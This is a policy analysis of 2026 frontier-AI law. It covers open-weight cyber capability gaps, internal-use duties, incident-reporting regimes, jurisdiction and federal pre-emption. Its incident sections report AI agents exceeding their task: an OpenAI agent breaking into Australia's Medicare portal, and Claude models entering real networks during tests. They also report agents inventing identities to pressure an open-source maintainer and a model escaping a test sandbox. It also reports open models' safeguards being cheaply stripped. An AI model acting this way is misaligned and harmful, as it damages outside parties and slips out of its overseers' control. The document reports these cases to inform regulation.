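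Restrictions on publishing weights can be temporary. Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Most organisations could not repair their systems in two weeks, but a law could require a longer delay. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) instead favours regulating the firms that provide access to models, which in the K3 example would mean the American host. Such a rule would restrict fewer people but would not cover attackers who run the model themselves.

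### Months behind the frontier

When a capability appears first in closed models, defenders have time to prepare before open models catch up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's selected partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Several groups have measured this gap for hacking ability. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a separate set of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from Epoch AI.

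| Evaluator | Open model | Closed models with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at the time | 6–7 months |

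The gaps AISI measured are narrower than those it found for most of 2025, so open models seem to be less far behind. But the figure for the newer GLM-5.3 is no smaller than those for GLM-5.2, and the tests differ, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. AISI also considers its results from network simulations weaker evidence than those from short tasks, because it used fewer simulations.

The gap between open and closed models doesn't measure danger directly, because open models that stay six months behind still become more dangerous each year as all models improve. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack simulations at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models, but a hospital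 with old software needs to know what attackers can do now.

### Safeguards and marginal risk

The evidence on safeguards favours the critics. AISI found that the open models it tested had weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when the request was repeated. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM's developer, but AISI, which doesn't sell models, reports a similar weakness in other open models.

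Removing most of a model's refusals is cheap too. According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairmen's report cites an estimate of $4,400 to cut the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's newest model refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A developer should therefore judge an open model by what it can do without safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered, though this does not show that the instructions would have worked.

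A fair assessment also has to consider marginal risk, the harm that publication makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines and ordinary tools. If a criminal can already get the same help from three free models, a fourth makes little difference. But when developers apply this test one release at a time, they can miss risk that builds up across releases. Suppose five companies take turns publishing models, each slightly stronger than the last. Each company can truthfully claim to have added little, although the fifth model may be far more dangerous than the one that preceded the first. A regulator would need to set a fixed limit as well as compare each model with its predecessor.

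A model can add to marginal risk by being cheaper to use, even if it is no more capable than existing models. At advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Defenders get the same savings when they scan their own code.

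In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026), the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use open models, but nobody has shown that the attack would have failed without one. The risk of cyberattacks seems to justify testing the strongest open models before release, but not a general ban. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber results.

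### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of those two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. The best American open model was tenth in the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

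Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

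The chairmen compare this trend with the spread of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Huawei's equipment had to be removed from physical networks, whereas DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one might take six months. Sharma also notes that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. The report makes a stronger point about quality, citing researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, a flaw that ordinary tests could easily miss.

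The report's 12 recommendations include an American programme to develop open models, a standard for recording where models come from, and a list of the AI components in each product. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These are proposals. The part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed contained no accusation that the three companies had broken any law.

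Recording where models come from would be useful regardless of one's view on openness, because a company can't fix a flaw in a model it doesn't know it is using. The ban would protect government work but do little about misuse by criminals, who aren't federal contractors. The ban is also based on a model's country of origin rather than its abilities. It would keep a harmless Chinese translation model off a federal contractor's computers but allow an American open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

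## Internal use and incident reports

Developers usually use a new model internally for months before they release it. If a company finishes training a model in January and releases it to customers in July, California's law requires it to publish a transparency report in July. By then, the company may have spent six months using thousands of copies to write code and run experiments, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get.

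A model can do damage during those months. It can break into outsiders' computers, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. It can also speed up the company's research, so its successors arrive sooner than governments expect. And a thief can steal its weights.

### Duties before release

California, New York and Illinois require safety frameworks that cover extensive internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires a large developer to send a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response. The developer must send these summaries every three months, unless it sets another "reasonable schedule" and tells the office in writing.

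Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

The office receives only a summary of the assessment, and the act gives it no power to demand the full text or stop the model's use. The developer doesn't have to send anything before its staff start using a model. In the example above, the first summary might arrive in late March.

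New York and Illinois copy this duty with small changes. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer can depart from the three-month schedule only if the state's new AI office agrees. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's act lets officials forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but doesn't mention forwarding the summaries.

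Internal use is less regulated elsewhere. Britain has no rule on it, and China's Interim Measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. President Trump's June order allows but does not require developers to show officials a model still in development. The export-control directive to Anthropic did restrict internal use, but only by foreign staff.

### When a model reaches the EU market

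The EU AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time for distribution or use in the course of business. Whether an unreleased model can count as placed on the market is disputed.

Those who think the EU AI Act can't apply to internal use cite an article that excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On this reading, a company could use a model internally for a year without having to give the AI Office a risk assessment.

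Some people argue that using a model internally can sometimes count as placing it on the market under the EU AI Act. They cite a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that internal uses outside the exemption do count, and the European Commission's guidelines take that view. A developer whose unreleased model writes most of the code for its paid chatbot might therefore already have placed that model on the market. The argument is weaker for a model that only helps researchers design experiments.

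Article 55 also refers to risks from a model's "development", and a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends. No court has decided how these provisions fit together, but the most natural reading is that a company preparing to release a model must manage its risks throughout development, while a model that its developer never intends to release stays outside the Act unless its internal use is essential to a product.

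The Code of Practice reduces the uncertainty for companies that signed it. They promise to protect unreleased weights and to run lighter evaluations at set points during development, such as when training compute reaches certain levels. The full risk assessment is still due only before release.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers:

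- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

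If foreign spies copied the weights of a company's best model, this definition would not require the company to report the theft until someone was hurt. California's whistleblower section uses a broader definition, which includes weight theft that causes property loss, but it doesn't determine what companies must report. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one of the changes that narrowed the bill was limiting reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm."

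| Regime | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised annual totals, from January 2027 |
| New York, from 2027 | Same | New state AI office | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | Anonymised annual totals, from January 2028 |
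| Illinois, from 2027 | Same | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred | Anonymised annual totals, by January 2029 |
| All three states | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Nothing further |
| EU, Code of Practice | Serious incident | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No routine publication |
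| China, Interim Measures | Illegal content from a public service | Relevant authorities | No fixed number of days | No routine publication |
| UK and US federal government | No general duty for frontier models | None | None | Nothing |

The Code sets four deadlines for a signatory's initial report, counted from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
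- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

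When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as its length. California counts from the day a developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company might argue that it had discovered only odd log entries and was still working out what they meant. New York and the Illinois General Assembly left little room for that argument by counting from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred.

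California, New York and Illinois would accept a federal incident-reporting procedure in place of their own. If the federal government adopted incident rules at least as strict as California's, the state's emergency office could designate them, and developers could then meet the state's reporting duty by following the federal rules. New York would also require a copy of each report, and Illinois would require the federal rules to include independent audits.

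LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences incident reports will have. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, may review those from the public, and may forward either to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 doesn't require the office to investigate or to warn anyone. Large developers that fail to report face a fine.

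### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to obtain non-public data from one health agency and then broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

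OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, using an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email a day and a half later. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation".

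California's was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it probably didn't require a report. Nobody stole the weights, and no one is known to have been hurt. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but the breach fell far short of the law's threshold for casualties or damage.

When an agent reads some settings files, a risk of mass casualties doesn't seem to have "materialised". A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised on a small scale, since the law doesn't say that the resulting harm must reach the threshold. The clause on deception doesn't fit either, because although the agent got past the Australian government's defences, there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The company's logs could change that conclusion. The law also applies only if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is uncertain.

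The EU Code is a closer fit, because OpenAI signed it and its five-day tier covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But it may not apply, because the model may never have reached the EU market, the victim was outside the EU, and a breach that exposed no personal data may not be "serious". The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that hadn't signed the Code would have a stronger argument for not reporting one.

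The table assumes that each rule applied and that OpenAI first knew enough on 12 August. If it knew earlier, the deadlines would have been earlier.

| Rule | Would a report have been due? | Deadline if so |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | 27 August |
| New York and Illinois | No, not yet in force; probably not even if they had been | 15 August |
| 24-hour rule | No, there was no apparent danger to life | 13 August |
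| EU Code | Uncertain | 17 August |
| UK and China | No | None |

Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach to California and had done so on time, Australia might not have learned of it any sooner. The California office receiving the report would have had no duty to tell the victim, and the act does not list foreign governments among the bodies to which officials may forward reports. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", might include foreign governments.

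### Anthropic's models on real networks

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth in August and disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic says an outside partner built all four tests, and that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and has since notified everyone affected. On 4 August Britain's AISI disclosed an incident in its own tests of Mythos 5, which it had deliberately connected to the internet.

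California's definition again seems to exclude all of these cases. Anthropic reported no injuries and no damage near $1 billion. It also found no attempt at concealment in the four cases from its partner's tests, so the clause on deception appears not to apply to them. In AISI's case, agents did use deception, inventing online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project. But the clause covers only deception of the developer, and the maintainer had no connection to Anthropic.

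S.B. 53 requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, so Anthropic would have had to report one even if it occurred during a test inside a British government institute. AISI or the testing partner could also have reported it through California's public channel, but LawAI notes that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation for doing so.

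The fourth case dates from January 2026, the month California's law took effect, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August. If it had been reportable, a report on 9 September would have met California's 15-day deadline only if Anthropic had found the case on or after 25 August. For the three cases disclosed on 30 July, the deadline would have been 14 August at the latest.

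Under the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, the five-day tier could apply if the break-ins were serious breaches. The deadline would then have been 4 August at the latest for the three earlier cases and 5 September at the latest for the fourth. The later date was four days before publication, though Anthropic may have told the AI Office privately. Mythos 5 was already available to selected partners when AISI disclosed its case, so the argument that the model had not reached the market is weaker there. The case involving an early version of Opus 4.6 is more doubtful, because the exclusion for pre-market testing might cover it.

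The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model is harder to classify under the state definition. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the model escaped from a closed test environment and obtained internet access. This bypassed one of OpenAI's controls, but the law also requires "deceptive techniques". No court has decided whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the company that wrote the software.

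### Should the law reach inside the laboratory?

These cases support rules that begin before release. The victims weren't customers, so a careful decision about when to launch could not have protected them. Tying duties to release also gives a company a reason to keep its strongest model internal, where it can use the model for research and avoid most of those duties. If officials learned of a new hacking ability while a model was still internal, they would have more time to warn hospitals and utilities.

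But internal use is difficult to define. A training run produces many intermediate versions, and developers find out what each can do by using it. A law that required every version to pass tests before anyone used it would be circular, because testing a version means using it. More testing alone would not have prevented the incidents, since all of Anthropic's happened during tests meant to measure danger, and OpenAI's happened during training and evaluation.

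Direct regulation could also slow safety research, which often requires models without safeguards. A government file describing unreleased models would attract spies. Opponents can add that breaking into a computer is already illegal in most countries. But these offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended. OpenAI's agent had been asked only to research medical spending, so prosecutors might struggle to find anyone who meant to commit the crime.

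A duty to contain models would avoid the circularity. From the start of training, a developer would have to keep risky tests off the open internet, record what its agents do and be able to stop them quickly. This targets what went wrong in the tests run by Anthropic's partner more directly than the draft SAFE AI Act's requirement to test before internal use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security, but also to the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Containment would limit the damage from the second problem but would not fix it. It would also make some tests less realistic, which is why AISI had allowed internet access.

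Legislators could also lower the threshold for reporting. Companies would object that they would have to report thousands of trivial events, and that could happen. When Anthropic searched its records for further break-ins, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A second scan found the four known cases and nothing else as serious. Requiring a report for every sign of internet access would be useless. Legislators could instead require one for every unauthorised entry into someone else's system, which would have produced a handful of reports from that search. The same law could require the developer to tell the system's owner, which none of the three state laws does.

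The law would also need to require companies to search their records. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part of the delay.

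## Which government's law applies to a release

A developer can offer a model to most of the world on the same day, so several governments' laws may apply to one release. Whether a law applies usually depends on where the developer offers the model, and less often on where the developer trains it. Within the United States, politicians also disagree about whether states should regulate frontier models at all.

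### Where a company trains a model and where it offers it

New York has the clearest rule of the three states. Its RAISE Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate, covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A Texan developer with one paying customer in Buffalo would seem to meet that test, and so would a company that trained a model in New York and sold it only abroad. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, so the customer would have no duties under the act.

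California's S.B. 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no territorial clause. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the law as applying to developers that train models in California, but the statute contains no such condition. California's courts generally presume that a state law doesn't reach conduct entirely outside the state. A San Francisco company that trains its models in Texas is therefore covered, and a foreign company that sells to Californians probably is too. The Illinois General Assembly limited its registration duty to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in Illinois, but set no territorial test for the other duties.

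The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A developer that trained its model in Texas still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law if it sells the model in France. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the European Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider.

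China's Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including services run from abroad. The internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

| Regime | Model trained there, offered only elsewhere | Model trained elsewhere, offered there |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| New York | Covered | Covered |
| Illinois | Registration; other duties probably | Registration; other duties probably |
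| European Union | Generally not covered | Covered |
| China | No filing | Filing, if the service is open to the public |

A developer can avoid the European and Chinese rules by staying out of those markets, but a company based in California can't avoid its home state's law by turning away Californian customers. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download can no longer choose its markets.

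### One launch in five jurisdictions

Suppose a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains its first frontier model in Texas, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has no staff in New York or Illinois. It settles on the amount of compute and starts training on 1 October 2026, and plans to open a hosted chatbot to the public worldwide on 1 March 2027.

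| Latest date | Document | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | Safety framework under California's law | The public, on the company's website |
| 15 October 2026 | Notice that the model will meet the EU's capability condition | European Commission |
| 12 November 2026 | Safety framework under the Code, unredacted | AI Office |
| About 31 December 2026 | Filing application with security assessment | China's internet regulator, through a local office |
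| About 1 January 2027, then every three months | Summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services; the New York and Illinois agencies once their laws apply |
| 1 March 2027 | Disclosure statements | New York's AI office; Illinois's emergency management agency |
| 1 March 2027 | Transparency report for all three states; safety framework for New York | The public |
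| 1 March 2027 | Model report | AI Office |
| 1 March 2027 | Technical information; summary of training content | Companies that build on the model; the public |
| 1 January 2028 | Safety framework for Illinois, where annual audits also begin | The public |

California's first deadline falls five months before the launch because a company becomes a frontier developer under state law when it starts training. The New York and Illinois statements would be due on 1 January if staff in those states were already working on the model or using it. The company must also appoint a representative in the EU before it launches there. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full model report can follow by 22 March.

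Only the Chinese step requires the company to wait for an official's decision. The date in the table assumes that the review takes two months, Beijing's average, and a slower review would delay only the Chinese launch. The Chinese step is the least realistic, because American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their services out of mainland China.

The developer can also voluntarily show the model to the US government and let Britain's AISI test it. Refusing to show it to the US government could be risky, because the Commerce Department could respond with an export control that stopped the foreign launches.

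### Documents that serve several governments

The company can publish one system card as its transparency report in all three states, because each statute allows the required information to appear in a larger document. The card must include machine-readable risk summaries for Illinois. One safety framework can also satisfy all three statutes if it is detailed enough for New York. The two disclosure statements must contain almost the same facts.

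The EU's Code requires a fuller framework, including the company's reasons for considering a risk acceptable. The company could write one document to that standard and publish a redacted version in the United States. But it could be fined $1 million in each state for breaking a single promise in the American framework, so its lawyers may prefer to make that framework shorter.

The company can reuse much of the testing for its American transparency report in its European model report. The Chinese application overlaps little with either report because its test is mostly about unacceptable content. To pass, the company might have to retrain the model to answer questions about Chinese politics differently. If retraining produced a "substantially modified version", California's law could require another transparency report, even if the company offered that version only in China.

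### Federal attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. It requires an act of Congress, so a president can't pre-empt state law by an order alone. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. While Congress was debating the moratorium, New York's Senate approved the first version of the RAISE Act, according to CSIS.

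The Trump administration then tried other means. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which threatened to restrict federal funds for states with "onerous" AI laws and ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The department announced its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*.

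In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. By June, Illinois and other states were nevertheless regulating AI more, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

The most detailed attempt at a compromise was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a draft on 4 June. For three years, the act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the models' use or deployment (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

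That distinction is hard to apply to frontier laws. California's safety framework covers both how a company builds a model and how it decides to release it, but the transparency report is due only on deployment. A document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and still let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. The bill itself did not distinguish federalizing a law from pre-empting it.

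The draft would have been stricter than the state laws in some ways. It set fines of up to $1 million a day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for one violation in California. It would also have required audits nationwide, while Illinois is the only state that requires them now.

The senators who discussed a federal power to block unsafe models in September also planned to override state AI laws, according to Stan, but their talks stalled. Other bills from later in 2026 would set a federal floor, leaving stronger state laws in force. New York could then still adopt the minimum safety standards that Senator Gounardes has proposed, which the June draft probably would have prevented until the three years were over.

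Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Democratic majorities to leave the patchwork of state laws in place at first, but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

No one is publicly known to have challenged the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois in court. In August 2026, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) still described such challenges as a possibility. The lawsuits so far concern other kinds of AI law, and xAI brought the two most prominent.

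xAI's first suit is against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in violation of the Constitution, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A developer could make the argument about compelled speech against S.B. 53 too, since that law also requires publication. The argument about trade secrets would be weaker because S.B. 53 lets companies redact them.

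On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over an AI law that was not specific to frontier models. The Justice Department joined xAI's side two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement completely. Colorado's lawmakers then moved to replace the law with a narrower one. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts the case as the federal task force's first victory. Because Colorado gave way so quickly, the case is weak evidence of what would happen if California defended S.B. 53.

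One of xAI's claims against Colorado would matter for any state law on AI. The company argued that Colorado was regulating transactions outside its borders because its law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever that happened, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The claim relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states. Under it, a state may not unduly burden that trade even when Congress has not acted.

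The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that some state AI proposals are vulnerable on this ground. It thinks they impose costs on the rest of the country that outweigh the local benefits, and leave developers few ways to reduce those costs. But the Supreme Court has made such cases harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs bred in confined stalls, and pork producers challenged the ban because it affected farms in other states. The court held that effects outside the state were not enough to make the ban unlawful, as American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, acknowledges.

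The frontier laws look easier to defend than the pork law because they require developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, whereas farmers had to change how they housed their animals. New York's territorial clause may also help the RAISE Act survive a challenge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A judge could still find the burden excessive if many states imposed conflicting duties.

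Industry support may also help explain the lack of lawsuits. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the Illinois bill before the legislature passed it. Having endorsed it, either company would find it awkward to sue over it now.

### The case for one national rule

Companies release the same model nationwide, so a strict state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are based, which could turn the three states' laws into a national one. Supporters of federal pre-emption can object that voters in other states, such as Ohio, had no say in those laws. They can also argue that catastrophic AI risks are a national security issue, and that federal agencies have classified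 intelligence and testers that most states lack.

California and Illinois have accepted the argument for uniformity within their own borders. California's S.B. 53 overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Illinois reserves regulation of such models to the state.

The argument about cost is currently weaker because the three laws are so similar, even in their thresholds and definitions. Where they differ, a company can usually follow the strictest one, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

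In the launch example, a single federal law with the same duties would cut the number of disclosure statements from two to at most one, and the number of quarterly summaries from 12 a year to four. Those savings are small for a company with revenue of $2 billion. Companies with revenue below $500 million don't have to file either document.

Pre-emption also wouldn't remove the larger difference between American and EU law. CSIS finds EU law covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. The company in the example would still have to write its model report for the AI Office.

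The burden of complying with state laws could grow if their requirements diverge. New York's office can add reporting duties by rule, and Michigan is considering different criteria for which developers to cover. If New York required one kind of biological test before release and Illinois required another, a company might have to do both. Such differences would make a national law more useful than it is now.

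### The case for state laws

States have made rules, but Congress has passed none. A federal law that removed the state rules without an equally strong replacement would leave the public with less protection. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He didn't think the June draft met that test. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum into a maximum.

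His objection is strongest for a technology that changes as quickly as AI does. The June draft's three-year limit was a real concession compared with the ten-year moratorium of 2025, but three years is still a long time. If Congress had passed the draft and a new danger had appeared a year later, the states might have had to wait two more years to regulate how developers dealt with it, unless Congress acted first.

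State laws also let legislators see what works. CSIS calls the states test beds and notes that the strictest proposals failed while more moderate ones became law. Illinois will soon test whether annual audits reveal anything California's system misses. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes mandated transparency, which all three states chose, as the right starting point.

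States can reduce the differences between their laws by copying one another. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act as part of a push for a state-led national framework, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). New York had already rewritten its law to match California's more closely.

The three laws also defer to federal law in some cases. Under its own terms, S.B. 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Congress could simplify incident reporting without overriding any state law. California and New York could accept a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own, but Illinois would accept one only if it also required independent audits like those in the Illinois law.
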